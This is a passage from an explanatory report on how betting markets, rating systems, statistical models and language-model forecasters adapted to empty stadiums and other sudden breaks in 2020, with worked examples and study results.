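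Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, measured how far small open language models shifted their forecasts after receiving a news item. They compared each shift with that of human forecasters on Metaculus, across 1,613 question-news pairs. The models often moved in the right direction but by far too little. This comparison is close to a response ratio, with the human shift in place of the measured change. It avoids the noise in outcomes, but a model that makes the same mistake as the humans gets a perfect score.

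Altering the news is a more demanding check. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tests forecasting systems on real news passages in which exactly one material fact has been changed. The football version would be a report of the 2020 restart that keeps the two-month layoff, the crowded calendar and the five substitutions, but in which the fans return. A forecaster that reasons about crowds should forecast nearly the full home advantage of 0.26 goals. Forecaster D, which halves home advantage after any long stoppage, would still forecast 0.13. A language model that has memorized the results of the ghost games might do the same, although it could also be treating the report as false.

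Nobody can score the altered-news forecast against a result, because the fans did not return. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026) has the same problem with invented future conditions, so it instead measures whether the forecast fits the description. For the restart, the researcher can compare the altered-news forecast with the same forecaster's forecasts for ordinary seasons.

A forecaster might also react to the form of a question. It may infer from "if the stadiums are empty, what will happen?" that something ought to change. Researchers can test for this with a placebo, a condition with no content, though this doesn't test whether a response to real content is sensible. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) told language models that a civilization in a strategy game had become a republic and asked them to forecast events in the game. They scored the forecasts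 with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a placebo and 0.360 with the real condition. The model was clearly reacting to the content, but its forecasts scored worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25.

### Copied odds, habits and human edits

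A forecasting program can score well by copying market prices. In *ForecastGym*, market prices had a Brier score of 0.176, while five recent language models with access to news scored between 0.208 and 0.244. A program that repeated the market price would have beaten all five. If such a program passed the ghost-game test, its success would be due to the bettors' judgment.

Researchers can check whether a forecaster is copying the betting odds by withholding them, but a news report can mention the odds, and a model's training data may contain them. Altering the odds reveals more. If the researcher shifts the quoted handicap by half a goal and the forecast shifts by nearly as much, the forecaster is relying on the market. Researchers can also rule out copying by collecting forecasts before bookmakers publish their odds.

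A forecaster could also get the empty-stadium question right without understanding the mechanism, simply by halving every effect it hears about, because the correct forecast was about half the usual home advantage. The NBA bubble would reveal this habit, because the correct forecast there was zero home advantage and the forecaster would still predict half.

Regressing results on forecasts across many breaks shows whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates or shrinks effects. Vivalt's slopes for the three newest models she tested were between 0.86 and 0.90, so an extra 0.10 in the forecast went with an extra 0.09 or so in the result. The models exaggerated slightly; a slope well above 1 would have indicated shrinking. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found that people also overestimated treatment effects on average across 100 projects, though the average forecast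 still predicted the results quite well. A forecaster that learned to correct for this by shrinking every predicted effect would do well on most social experiments without understanding any of them.

Detecting human override depends mostly on good records. If the firm saves its software's output before anyone edits it, the researcher can calculate separate response ratios for the software and the published forecast. The difference between the ratios is the editors' contribution. Without the saved output, the researcher can only assess the firm as a whole.

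### Outcomes that should not move

Negative control outcomes are a standard way for epidemiologists to look for a second cause. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) defines them as outcomes that the treatment cannot affect, preferably ones exposed to the same biases as the outcome of interest. Its main example is the effect of flu vaccination on hospital admissions for influenza. People who look after their health are more likely to get vaccinated and may stay out of hospital for other reasons. If vaccinated people also had fewer broken bones, which the vaccine cannot prevent, the comparison would be suspect.

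For football, a good control would be a league that hardly anyone attends, which had the same layoff and calendar but almost no crowd to lose. If home advantage fell there too, something other than missing spectators lowered it. The league can also be used to check forecasters, since one that predicts a large fall there has not based its forecast on the crowd.

Finding no change in such a league would be reassuring only if the sample were large, because failing to detect bias may reflect a lack of data (*The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies*, 2022). Comparing 500 amateur matches before the shutdown with 500 after it would give a standard error of about 0.11 goals, so the comparison could easily miss a bias as large as the whole crowd effect. Detecting a bias would not make the main result worthless. If home advantage in the amateur league fell by 0.04 goals, the researcher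 could subtract that from the main estimate of 0.128 and accept a wider interval.

A related check is whether a forecaster is too accurate. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) recommends testing a model in a setting where strong performance would cast doubt on it. Football is such a setting because results depend heavily on luck. Team ratings explain about a fifth of the variation in goal margins, so a forecaster whose predictions explained half of it in the ghost games would almost certainly have seen the scores. Researchers can test a leakage measure by planting leakage, as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) does with up to 64 answer-revealing documents per question.

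### Partial removal and reversal

Partly filled stadiums are useful for testing forecasters, even though they were a poor way to measure the crowd's effect. The researcher can ask for forecasts of the same match with no spectators, 5,000, 25,000 and a full stadium. Forecaster D gives the same forecast for all four. Forecaster E has the right causes but overestimates how much a yellow card affects goals, so its forecast rises too steeply with crowd size. Asking E to forecast the number of cards as well would show where the mistake is, because its card forecasts would be right and its goal forecasts wrong.

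The first forecast after the fans return provides a second test. It exposes forecasters that had adjusted to the ghost games only by averaging recent margins. It does not expose D. The new season did not follow a long stoppage, so D goes back to forecasting 0.26 goals, as B does.

The fans' return also helps to test whether their absence caused the fall in home advantage. If a lasting change, such as a new rule, had caused it, home advantage should have stayed low after the fans came back. A temporary disruption is harder to rule out because it may fade at about the time the crowds return. This is even harder in the Bundesliga, where Schank and colleagues found that home advantage recovered while stadiums were still mostly empty, leaving little for the returning fans to restore.

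## How betting markets priced the empty stadiums

Public archives hold the odds bookmakers quoted before every game played without fans, so the betting market's expectations are better documented than those of any other forecaster in 2020. Economists have used these odds to argue both that the market badly misjudged the effect of empty stadiums and that it judged the effect almost exactly right. Much of the dispute is about how to interpret six weeks of German football.

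### Turning odds into forecasts

Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet pays back for each unit staked. Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.00 on a home win, 3.50 on a draw and 3.80 on an away win. The inverses of these odds are 0.500, 0.286 and 0.263, which add up to 1.049. The extra 0.049 is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each inverse by 1.049 makes them add up to one and gives probabilities of about 48% for a home win, 27% for a draw and 25% for an away win.

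An Asian handicap gives the weaker team a head start in goals, chosen so that a bet on either side has about the same chance of winning. With a handicap of −1.5 on the home team, a bet on that team wins only if it scores at least two more goals than the visitors. Handicaps move in steps of a quarter of a goal. At −1.25, half of the stake goes on −1 and half on −1.5, so if the home team wins by exactly one goal, its backers get half of their stake back and lose the rest. Because both sides pay close to even money, the handicap gives the market's estimate of the goal difference to the nearest quarter. If two equal teams meet and the home side has a handicap of −0.25, the market's estimate of home advantage is about a quarter of a goal. A smaller change in home advantage is visible only in the average handicap over many matches, because it moves the handicap by a step in only some of them.

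Ordinary home, draw or away odds and Asian handicap odds can imply different forecasts for the same match. Hegarty and Whelan (2025), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, found that ordinary bets on outsiders return much less on average than those on favourites, so the odds exaggerate outsiders' chances. Asian handicap bets don't have this bias and carry lower margins, so they are the better guide to what the market expects. The studies that found mispricing in matches played in empty stadiums relied on ordinary win odds.

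Some home-win odds rose before the German restart. SBC News' *Home struggles support higher odds as Bundesliga returns* (2020) reports that the odds of a Dortmund win rose from 1.52 on the Monday to 1.65 on the day of the match, and Hoffenheim's from 2.00 to 2.30. Ignoring bookmakers' margins, the implied chance of winning fell from 66% to 61% for Dortmund and from 50% to 43% for Hoffenheim. Bettors had known for more than a week that the stadiums would be empty, and team news could explain part of the movement. Still, these prices predate the first match of the restart, so they are part of the market's first forecast.

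### The case for mispricing

Deutscher, Winkelmann and Ötting (2020), in *Bookmakers' mispricing of the disappeared home advantage in the German Bundesliga*, compared odds with results in the 83 Bundesliga matches played without spectators in the 2019–20 season. They averaged the odds of at least 30 bookmakers for each match. They fitted a logistic regression to bets from six seasons to see whether anything besides the probability implied by the odds helped predict which bets would win. In an efficient market, prices reflect all available information, so nothing else should help.

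Visiting teams did much better in empty stadiums than the odds implied. By the regression's estimates, a team given a 40% chance of winning without spectators would actually win about 28% of the time at home and about 50% away. Betting on every visiting team would have made a profit of 14.7%, while betting on every home team would have lost 33.8%. The regression showed no sign that the odds became more accurate in later rounds.

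The profit is weaker evidence than the regression. A bet at odds of 3 that wins a third of the time has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the stake, so the average return on 83 such bets has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Bets also made money when stadiums were full. Those on home teams made 6.2% in the closing rounds of the previous five seasons, and those on visitors made 5.5% in 2019–20 before the grounds closed.

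Deutscher and colleagues conclude that bookmakers did not change their pricing at all. But their comparison shows only that the odds didn't match the results, which would also happen if bookmakers had adjusted the odds too little. To see whether the odds changed, a researcher has to separate home advantage from team strength.

Meier, Flepp and Franck (2021), in *Are sports betting markets semistrong efficient?*, studied several top European leagues and found that the odds overstated home teams' chances when matches were first played without spectators, mostly because of the Bundesliga. A betting strategy based on this error made money for more than a month. The same error appeared on betting exchanges, where customers bet against each other, which makes it less likely that bookmakers knew the right probabilities and chose to offer different ones.

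Fischer and Haucap did control for team strength, using the market value of the players, league position, recent results and many other variables. They could therefore estimate how far the odds moved in each of the top two German divisions:

| | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| Home-win probability in the odds | −2.0 points | −1.4 points |
| Away-win probability in the odds | +3.6 points | +1.6 points |
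| Actual share of home wins, end of 2019/20 | −12.1 points | +1.6 points |
| Actual share of home wins, 2020/21 | −2.5 points | +3.5 points |
| Return on home bets, end of 2019/20 | −31.0% | +11.7% |
| Return on away bets, end of 2019/20 | +16.2% | −17.8% |
| Return on home bets, 2020/21 | −5.6% | +5.8% |
| Return on away bets, 2020/21 | −15.7% | −12.2% |

The market did react, but by much less than home results fell in the first division that summer. Fischer and Haucap estimate that the odds overstated a first-division home team's chance of winning by 16.5 percentage points in the first ghost round. This error shrank by about 0.7 points a round and disappeared after about 23 rounds, because home teams started winning again while the odds hardly changed.

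Fischer and Haucap base their case mainly on this lack of movement in the odds. Semi-strong efficiency requires prices to reflect public information as it arrives, and the poor home results were widely reported. Yet they found that surprising results in one round did not affect the odds in the next. Odds from five other bookmakers, collected a day or two before each match, followed the same pattern. Fischer and Haucap suggest that years of watching home teams win had made bettors slow to change their minds. Marway, in *Are English Football Betting Markets Efficient*, also concludes that the odds did not fully reflect the loss of home advantage in the top two English divisions.

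Backing every visiting team in the first division and every home team in the second was simple only in hindsight, though Fischer and Haucap call both strategies simple. It is hard to see what could have suggested this combination in May. Anyone who kept backing first-division visitors because of the summer's results would have lost 15.7% the following season. Betting on every draw was easier to think of, and that summer it made 5.0% in the first division and 17.7% in the second. But draws had also been profitable in both divisions before the pandemic, so this profit is little evidence that the market misjudged the empty stadiums.

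### Three seasons in four leagues

Hegarty and Whelan studied the same question over a longer period. Their data cover all 4,338 matches in the top German, Italian, English and Spanish leagues from 2018/19 to 2020/21. Of these, 1,783 had no spectators and 79 had a greatly reduced crowd.

They regressed the goal difference on an indicator for these 1,862 matches, the league, and the gap between the two teams' ratings by the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight. Then they ran the same regression with the Asian handicap in place of the goal difference:

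| | Home advantage before | Reduction without crowds | Home advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.259 | 0.128 (standard error 0.050) | 0.131 |
| Asian handicap | 0.313 | 0.153 (standard error 0.009) | 0.160 |

Both reductions are 49% of the earlier home advantage. The response ratio is 1.2, and the two reductions differ by only half a standard error. This is a good result for the market, but the results are so noisy that forecasts of 0.05 or 0.20 would also have fitted them.

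Hegarty and Whelan then repeated both regressions, starting with the first 40 ghost games and adding 40 at a time. In the first 40 games, the handicaps already included a reduction of about 0.10 goals. The estimate from results jumped above 0.5 and then fell towards 0.13, while the estimate from handicaps stayed between 0.10 and 0.16.

A loss of more than 0.5 goals would have meant that visitors had a bigger advantage than home teams had with full stadiums. The Bundesliga's first six rounds strongly influenced that estimate. The confidence intervals for the successive samples were so wide at this stage that all but one included the market's final figure.

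The market did somewhat worse on home wins than on goals. In the equivalent regressions for wins, Hegarty and Whelan report coefficients of −0.116 for results and −0.138 for the odds, and describe them as close. But the first comes from a probit model and the second from a logit model, which gives coefficients about 1.6 times as large in these data. On the probit scale, the coefficient for the odds is about −0.09, three quarters the size of the one for results. The difference is smaller than one standard error, but the market removed slightly too much home advantage from its handicaps and perhaps too little from its win odds, which may partly explain why studies of win odds report an underreaction.

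### Slow learning or sound judgement

Hegarty and Whelan also tested efficiency as the other studies did, by checking whether home teams in ghost games won less often than the odds implied. The result depends on when the data end. The table converts their coefficients to approximate percentage points and gives standard errors in brackets. A negative number means the odds overrated home teams.

| Ghost games included | All four leagues | Without the Bundesliga |
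|---|---|---|
| First 40 | −21 (10) | −6 (9) |
| First 340 | −2.7 (3.1) | +1.3 (3.1) |
| First 640 | −3.1 (2.3) | −2.1 (2.4) |
| First 940 | −4.8 (2.0) | −2.8 (2.1) |
| First 1,240 | −3.4 (1.8) | −1.8 (1.9) |
| All | −1.7 (1.6) | −1.6 (1.8) |

The error is statistically significant after 40 games and again after 940, but not in the full data, and it is never significant when the Bundesliga is excluded. Nearly all the estimates are negative, which is consistent with a slight underreaction. But each sample contains the one before it, so the estimates are not independent evidence.

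Hegarty and Whelan accept most of the facts that Fischer and Haucap report. Home teams in Germany did very badly at first and then recovered, but the odds did not move with their results. If German players were truly at a disadvantage at home until they got used to the silence, the odds failed to reflect a large change and its reversal. If home teams had a run of bad luck, the odds were right not to move, and adjusting them to follow the results would have made the forecasts worse.

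Luck is a more plausible explanation for the shortfall in home wins than it first looks. The odds for the 83 German matches implied about 35 home wins, but home teams won 27. In a single league, chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about one time in 25. Four big leagues restarted that summer, so the probability that at least one of them would start so badly was about one in seven. The recovery was also abrupt, with home teams winning 11 of the first 54 matches but 16 of the remaining 29, or 55%, which is more than they usually win with a crowd. If players had been slowly getting used to empty stadiums, the home win rate should not have risen above its usual level.

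Players in the other three leagues were just as new to empty stadiums when play resumed in June, so if unfamiliarity caused the German results, home teams in those leagues should have started badly too. The table shows no clear sign that they did. Fischer and Haucap stress that the Bundesliga's grounds are unusually full, but that doesn't explain the contrast with England, where top-division grounds are usually full as well.

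Three of the researchers who first reported the mispricing later co-wrote *Are Betting Markets Inefficient?* (Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues, 2024), which simulated betting markets with correct odds and found that a single season is still likely to contain statistically significant "inefficiencies". In 14 seasons of real football odds, biases appeared in individual seasons but did not persist or spread across leagues. These results are a reason for caution about the 83 ghost games, which amount to less than a third of one season in one league.

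*Information and price efficiency in the absence of home crowd advantage* (Hegarty, 2021) offers weak evidence for its conclusion that the betting market became more efficient without crowds. It compared 754 ghost games with the 754 matches before them and found that the Asian handicap explained 4.6 percentage points more of the variation in goal differences in the ghost games. But the regression has a free intercept, which absorbs any error the market makes equally in every match, so it can't show whether the market priced home advantage correctly. The significance test also counts 1,000 random resamples of the matches as 1,000 new observations. With 754 matches in each group, the difference has a standard error of nearly four points, so an improvement of 4.6 could easily be chance.

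On balance, the evidence favours Hegarty and Whelan's reading for the top leagues as a whole, but the question remains open for the Bundesliga. Schank and colleagues, who estimate that a home team's chance of winning initially fell by 13 percentage points, lean towards the explanation that players adapted.

### What bettors could have known

Even if the market was right to ignore the early results, it is unclear how bettors could have been so sure. After 120 ghost games, the estimated loss of home advantage was about 0.5 goals, with a standard error of about 0.15. The estimate from the 160 earlier matches behind closed doors was 0.11 goals, also with a standard error of 0.15. Someone who relied on these two sources should have weighted them equally and expected a loss of about 0.3 goals, but the handicaps never implied more than 0.16. By a rough calculation, so small a move was justified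 only if bettors knew the effect to within about 0.05 goals before the restart, three times as precisely as the research on closed matches had estimated it.

Bookmakers could have drawn on research into matches played without fans or derbies between teams that share a stadium, but the results of both were imprecise. Hegarty and Whelan call the market's accuracy "all the more remarkable" for this reason.

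Bettors could have reached the same forecast without any special knowledge of how much crowds matter. Visitors still had to travel and home teams still knew their pitch, so a total loss of home advantage was unlikely, and hardly anyone thought that crowds had no effect. Someone who knew only this would sensibly guess that half the advantage would disappear, and the market's reduction of 0.153 goals is almost exactly half of the full 0.313. They might also discount the first few weeks of results because teams were returning from a two-month layoff. This is still causal reasoning, because it involves listing the causes of home advantage and working out which are gone.

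We should treat the betting market as roughly one forecaster, not as dozens who independently reached the same answer. In Deutscher and colleagues' data, the correlation between any two bookmakers' odds was at least 0.969 for home wins and 0.945 for away wins. According to Fox Sports' *Sportsbooks struggled to adjust to pandemic-laden 2020 NFL season*, a bookmaker can't move too far from the consensus price.

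### Similar reductions in different leagues

Bettors' forecasts mostly did not differ between leagues and clubs, as they should have if bettors had a detailed model of how crowds affect results. In Italy's Serie A, Hegarty and Whelan's final estimate of the drop in home advantage is close to zero, yet the handicaps there stayed reduced by a similar amount to those in other leagues. In Germany's second division, the odds moved against home teams, but those teams won slightly more often than before.

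These could be mistakes caused by a rule of thumb, such as halving home advantage everywhere, or they could come from a sensible decision to use one estimate for all leagues. Results from a single league are noisy. With about 500 ghost games in Serie A, the estimated change has a standard error of about 0.1 goals, so a measured change of zero is only about one and a half standard errors from the market's forecast. The result for the second German division is a similar distance from the forecast. A bettor who had adjusted the forecast for each league to match its latest results would mostly have been reacting to chance variation.

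Hegarty and Whelan take this view and think that the market combined evidence from all the leagues. The Premier League fits this view less well, because the market was a little slower to reduce home advantage there, and there were early signs in English results that home advantage might have grown. Bettors may have given some weight to local results, or they may have had doubts about England from the start.

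Comparing the German divisions gives a better test, because a rule of thumb would ignore the size of the crowd. First-division grounds hold about 47,000 people on average and second-division grounds about 26,000. The odds on an away win moved by 3.6 points in the first division and 1.6 in the second. A forecaster who was thinking about crowds would also adjust more for the first division, although the difference is less than two standard errors.

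The differences between clubs are harder to explain. For clubs with twice the usual attendance, the home team's implied chance of winning fell by about 1.3 points more in the first division but about 2 points less in the second. No single belief about the effect of crowd size would explain both results. In the second division, the implied chance fell further for clubs with more standing room, where fans tend to be noisier, so bettors may have been considering atmosphere instead. However, Fischer and Haucap tried several such variables in each division, and some of these patterns may be due to chance.

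The evidence suggests that betting markets used a shared estimate of the crowd's effect, with some crude adjustments. This is more than a fixed rule for all empty stadiums, but much less than a model that could predict which clubs would suffer.

### Basketball

*Home advantage and mispricing in indoor sports' ghost games* (De Angelis and Reade, 2022) analysed 27,691 basketball matches from ten European leagues between 2004 and 2021, including 1,026 played without spectators. Home teams won 61.1% of matches before the pandemic and 56.0% of those without spectators. Basketball has no draws, so equal teams on neutral ground would each win half the time. Relative to that 50% baseline, home teams lost a little under half of their advantage.

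The odds fell by about 3.6 percentage points, or 3.8 after adjusting for team strength. The reduction appeared from the start and did not change significantly with the number of ghost games a team had played. De Angelis and Reade tested whether the odds were systematically wrong in ghost games, or in each team's first three home games without fans, and found no significant error in either.

The market succeeded here, with two qualifications. The odds fell by about 1.5 points less than the results, so bettors may again have underreacted slightly. That gap is about one standard error, and the estimate for the first three games has a standard error of at least four points, which is too large to rule out a pricing error nearly as big as the whole effect. Basketball also resumed later than football, as De Angelis and Reade point out, so bookmakers had already seen what happened in football.

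Bookmakers cut the home advantage in their basketball odds by about a third. This counts against the idea that they simply halved home advantage everywhere. They also didn't copy the German football results, which would have suggested removing it entirely.

### American football

NFL bettors use a point spread, which works like an Asian handicap but in points. In *How Much of 'Home Field Advantage' Comes from the Fans?*, Krieger and Davis (2022) compared spreads for professional and college games in the 2020 season with spreads from earlier seasons. They conclude that fans account for roughly half of home advantage, and that the market was too accurate for bettors to profit by assuming it had moved too little or too much.

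Home advantage in the NFL betting market fell by about half, as it did in association football, but the market adjusted differently. The NFL (2021) used betting data to estimate how many points bettors thought home advantage was worth, allowing for team strength, travel and rest. The average was 1.30 points in 2020, more than a point below 2019. It was 1.8 in the first seven weeks and 0.9 in the next seven. Compared with a 2019 value of at least 2.3 points, the reduction in the first seven weeks may have been as little as a fifth, and bettors added the rest after they had seen home teams struggle. The season's average therefore combines what bettors predicted in advance with what they learned from results.

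*Betting Market Efficiency during the COVID Crisis* (2021), a Haverford College thesis, reports the same quick adjustment and finds that it left no opportunity for profit. A betting market can therefore respond to results within weeks, and the stable handicaps in European football don't reflect how all betting markets behave. It is less certain that NFL bettors were right to respond. The home teams' losing record that season supports the lower figure, but 256 games are too few to settle the question.

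The NFL reduction also can't be attributed entirely to a forecast about crowds. The Ringer (2021) puts the average spread in favour of home teams at 1.06 points, the lowest on record, but notes that home advantage may have been shrinking before the stadiums emptied. The league's own estimates show the market's valuation of home advantage falling gradually from 3.30 points in 2006.

When the San Francisco 49ers had to move their remaining home games to Arizona that season, the bookmaker BetOnline cancelled the existing bets on the first of these games, as its rules required, and then reopened betting with the same spread. Its spokesman told The Ringer that the move would have caused alarm a year earlier. When there was no crowd to lose, the bookmaker treated leaving the home stadium as making almost no difference.

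## How statistical and machine-learning forecasters coped with sudden breaks

A bookmaker who hears that a stadium will be empty can change the odds that afternoon, but a rating system can adjust that quickly only if its formula has an input for the information or its owner edits a number. In the examples from 2020, either people made the change or the ratings adjusted only after new results came in. Few researchers have tested a trained match model on the games played in empty stadiums, so there is little direct evidence from sport. Cases in electricity and macroeconomics are better documented.

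### Sports ratings and their home bonus

Elo ratings, which come from chess, give each team a number and revise it after every match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result depends on the gap between the two ratings plus a bonus for the home side, and K controls how quickly the ratings change. According to nfelo's *an initial exploration of home field advantage in the nfl*, FiveThirtyEight's formula for American football before the pandemic gave the home side 55 rating points, worth 2.2 points on the scoreboard, and 4 more rating points for every 1,000 miles the visitors travelled. The formula separates travel from the rest of home advantage, but the 55 points combine the effects of the crowd and the familiar ground.

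A 55-point home bonus makes the home side a 58% favourite against an equal team. By the NFL's count, home teams won only about half of their games in 2020. A system that kept the full bonus would therefore have overrated them by about seven percentage points, or more than two standard errors. But home teams had done little better in 2019, so the bonus was probably too large even before the crowds left.

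New results do not correct a fixed home-advantage bonus in an Elo rating system. Suppose the bonus overstates the home team's expected result by 0.05 and the update factor K is 20. On average, the home team loses one rating point per match and the visitors gain one. Each team plays about half of its matches at home, so these errors cancel and the ratings stay roughly right. After a whole season in empty stadiums, the system still overstates the home team's expected result by as much as it did on the first day.

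Other ratings estimate home advantage from past games, and the more games they use, the more slowly the estimate responds to a break. Ken Pomeroy's college basketball ratings use each team's last 60 home and road conference games, or about three seasons in the Big Ten, according to the fan blog drgreenandwhite (2021), in *hoops analysis home court advantage*. If Michigan State's home advantage of 3.7 points had halved without fans, a full season of such games would have lowered the estimate only to about 3.1. The blogger had seen no change in any Big Ten team's value by February 2021 and doubted that Pomeroy had made a correction.

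A very short window, by contrast, makes a forecaster react to luck as well as to real changes. If a football rating re-estimated a league's home advantage from the latest five rounds, it would have at most 50 matches to use in the big leagues. The standard error would be about 0.25 goals, which is larger than the drop it would have to detect. A rating that had adjusted to the German results from the first ghost games would have been wrong the next season, when Schank and colleagues found that home results were back to normal.

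Some forecasters adjusted home advantage in their models by hand. Before the 2020–21 season, the college basketball blogger behind adamcwisports (2020) cut the home factor in his ratings from 1.3% to 1.0%, reasoning that missing fans would weaken it. This initial forecast came from his own judgment rather than the ratings formula. Home advantage in the first 438 games was at least 5 points per 100 possessions, about the same as in the three previous seasons. With so few games, the standard error is roughly three quarters of a point, so the results don't rule out the 1.2-point fall implied by his cut.

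A person's assumption can decide what a trained model forecasts, as happened in a baseball study from May 2020. For *COVID-19 countermeasures, Major League Baseball, and the home field advantage*, Ehrlich and Ghimire (2020) fitted a logistic regression to three seasons of games, with a neural network as a check. Playing at home raised a team's chance of winning by 6.4 percentage points compared with playing away. They then simulated a season without fans by removing the home effect completely. This was reasonable for a plan the league was considering, to gather all the teams around Phoenix, because that would also have removed the home grounds and most of the travel. But they attributed the loss of home advantage to the missing fans.

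The league played almost all its games in the teams' own parks, without crowds. Home teams won 55.7% of their games, slightly more than in the three previous seasons, according to the Society for American Baseball Research's *When the Fans Didn’t Go Wild*. The season had about 900 games, so this result is more than three standard errors above the 50% implied by assuming that home advantage would disappear entirely. Neither model could have provided evidence against that assumption, because nearly every game in the training data had a crowd.

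### A trained match model in the ghost games

The closest thing to a direct test is *A Bayesian Approach to Predict Football Matches with Changed Home Advantage* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022). It trained models to predict matches using nine seasons of the top English, Spanish, Italian and German leagues, then tested them on 2020–21, when most grounds were closed to spectators. One version used team strengths and a home advantage held constant through the pandemic. Another used values re-estimated from about 400 matches played without spectators in the summer of 2020, when home advantage had dropped from 0.35 goals to 0.17.

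| | No strength or home-advantage estimates | Fixed home advantage | Re-estimated home advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of five classifiers | 49.2% | 50.4% | 50.8% |
| Logistic regression | 50.6% | 52.1% | 52.3% |
| Random forest | 47.0% | 48.9% | 50.2% |
| Naïve Bayes | 47.9% | 48.2% | 47.8% |

The new home advantage improved average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or about five more correct results in a season of 1,446 matches. Lee, Kim and colleagues conclude that the correction works. An improvement is plausible, but luck could easily produce a difference of five matches. Even a perfect correction would have gained little, because a change of 0.18 goals alters the most likely result only in close matches.

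The result concerns updating, not foresight, because the researchers estimated the correction from ghost games and chose to add it. They also recommend a sixth method, which picks the most frequent score in a simulation, because it had the highest accuracy (52.5%). However, its probability forecasts were by far the worst, with an error of 0.30 compared with 0.20 for the logistic regression, so it would be a poor choice for anyone who needs the probability of a home win.

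A variable for attendance restrictions also helps models forecast matches played after crowds return. In *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, Csurilla and Csató (2026) trained models on European club matches from 2020/21 onwards and tested them on 2023/24 and 2024/25. They coded attendance restrictions by hand, marking 308 of the 556 matches in the first two seasons as restricted. They had to count all of 2020/21 as restricted because the attendance records were incomplete. The variable let the models estimate separate home effects for matches with and without restrictions. Without it, a model would have averaged the two conditions and predicted too little home advantage in full stadiums.

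### Five repairs for one small series

Outside sport, forecasters tried many repairs to their models in 2020. These repairs fall into five groups, and a hypothetical town's electricity use shows how each behaves. The town uses 100 units a day until a lockdown begins on day 1 and use falls to 80. Use returns to 100 when the lockdown ends on day 21. Each method forecasts one day ahead, and nothing else varies.

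| Method | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 6 | Day 21 | Day 22 | Average error, days 1–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual use* | *80* | *80* | *80* | *100* | *100* | |
| Shorter window (mean of the last five days) | 100 | 96 | 80 | 80 | 84 | 3 |
| Shifted intercept (add half of the latest error) | 100 | 90 | 80.6 | 80 | 90 | 2 |
| Extra noise (same forecast, wider range) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
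| Added driver, correct effect | 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Added driver, half the correct effect | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Borrowed from a neighbour whose use fell by 25% | 75 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 5 |

The driver measures how much people move about. The table assumes that the forecaster knows the driver's value a day ahead, which favours the forecaster. The neighbour locked down earlier and had already reopened by day 21.

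Average error is a poor measure of what the methods had learned. The short window and the shifted intercept both miss the whole drop on day 1 and the whole recovery on day 21, yet their average errors of 3 and 2 units are lower than those of the borrowed forecast and the driver with half the correct effect. The borrowed forecast predicted most of the drop in advance and the half-strength driver predicted half, but their remaining errors lasted 20 days. The ranking would change in a shorter lockdown. Over the first two days alone, the short window misses by an average of 18 units and the half-strength driver by 10.

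Practitioners usually combine repairs, and accurate forecasts can then hide a wrongly estimated effect. If a model gives the driver half the correct effect and also lets the intercept shift, the forecast is close to 80 after a week, with the driver and the intercept each supplying 10 units of the reduction. The mistake would not show in the second and third weeks of the lockdown. On day 21 the driver's share disappears but the intercept's remains, so the forecast is 90.

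### Forgetting faster: windows and intercepts

Using a shorter window means assuming that tomorrow will resemble the last few days in every respect. This does no harm in the example, where only the level matters. But real electricity demand also depends on temperature, the hour and the day of the week, and five mild days in April contain no information about demand on a cold day. Shifting the intercept keeps those relations and changes only the level, so it is the better choice if only the level changed.

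The French lockdown of 17 March 2020 changed more than the level. Demand fell by roughly 15%, in a country where day-ahead forecasts normally miss by only one or two per cent, and people who stayed at home also used power at different hours. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) studied the period in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. They started from a generalised additive model, which adds up separate curves for the effects of temperature, time and other variables. They then let the weight on each curve drift:

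demandₜ = θₜ · f(xₜ) + noise

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + drift

Here f(xₜ) contains the curves learned from earlier years, and θₜ contains their weights. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy data, revises the weights after each observation. With one weight and a curve fixed at 1, the filter moves the weight by a fraction P/(P + R) of the latest forecast error, where P is the variance of the error in the estimated weight and R is the variance of the noise. If P and R are equal, the filter corrects half of the forecast error, as in the table. If the filter is set to allow no drift, P shrinks towards zero and the weight stops adjusting to new data.

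This repair greatly reduced errors compared with the unadapted model, and it needed no information about the virus or the rules. That is convenient for a grid operator, but it also means the repair's success can't be used to explain why demand fell. The filter would have made the same corrections if a large factory had closed.

In a later forecasting competition, titled "Post-COVID Paradigm", competitors made day-ahead forecasts of a city's electricity demand in early 2021. De Vilmarest and Goude won with the same general approach, using filters of this kind to adapt ordinary statistical and machine-learning models. They describe it as a compromise between models that follow recent demand but ignore the weather and models that account for the effect of the weather but don't adapt. By 2021 the competitors had most of a year of pandemic data, so the competition rewarded good updating rather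 than the ability to predict the first lockdown.

### Discounting the shock: extra noise

The US unemployment rate rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.8% in April, about twenty times the rise of roughly half a point in the worst months of the 2008–09 recession. Ordinary regression chooses coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors, so an error twenty times the usual size counts as much as 400 usual ones. In macroeconomists' monthly models, a single month could therefore outweigh more than 30 years of data.

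Lenza and Primiceri (2022) proposed a repair in *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression After March 2020*. A vector autoregression predicts several variables, such as unemployment, spending and prices, from the recent values of all of them. With one lag, their version is

yₜ = c + B yₜ₋₁ + sₜ εₜ

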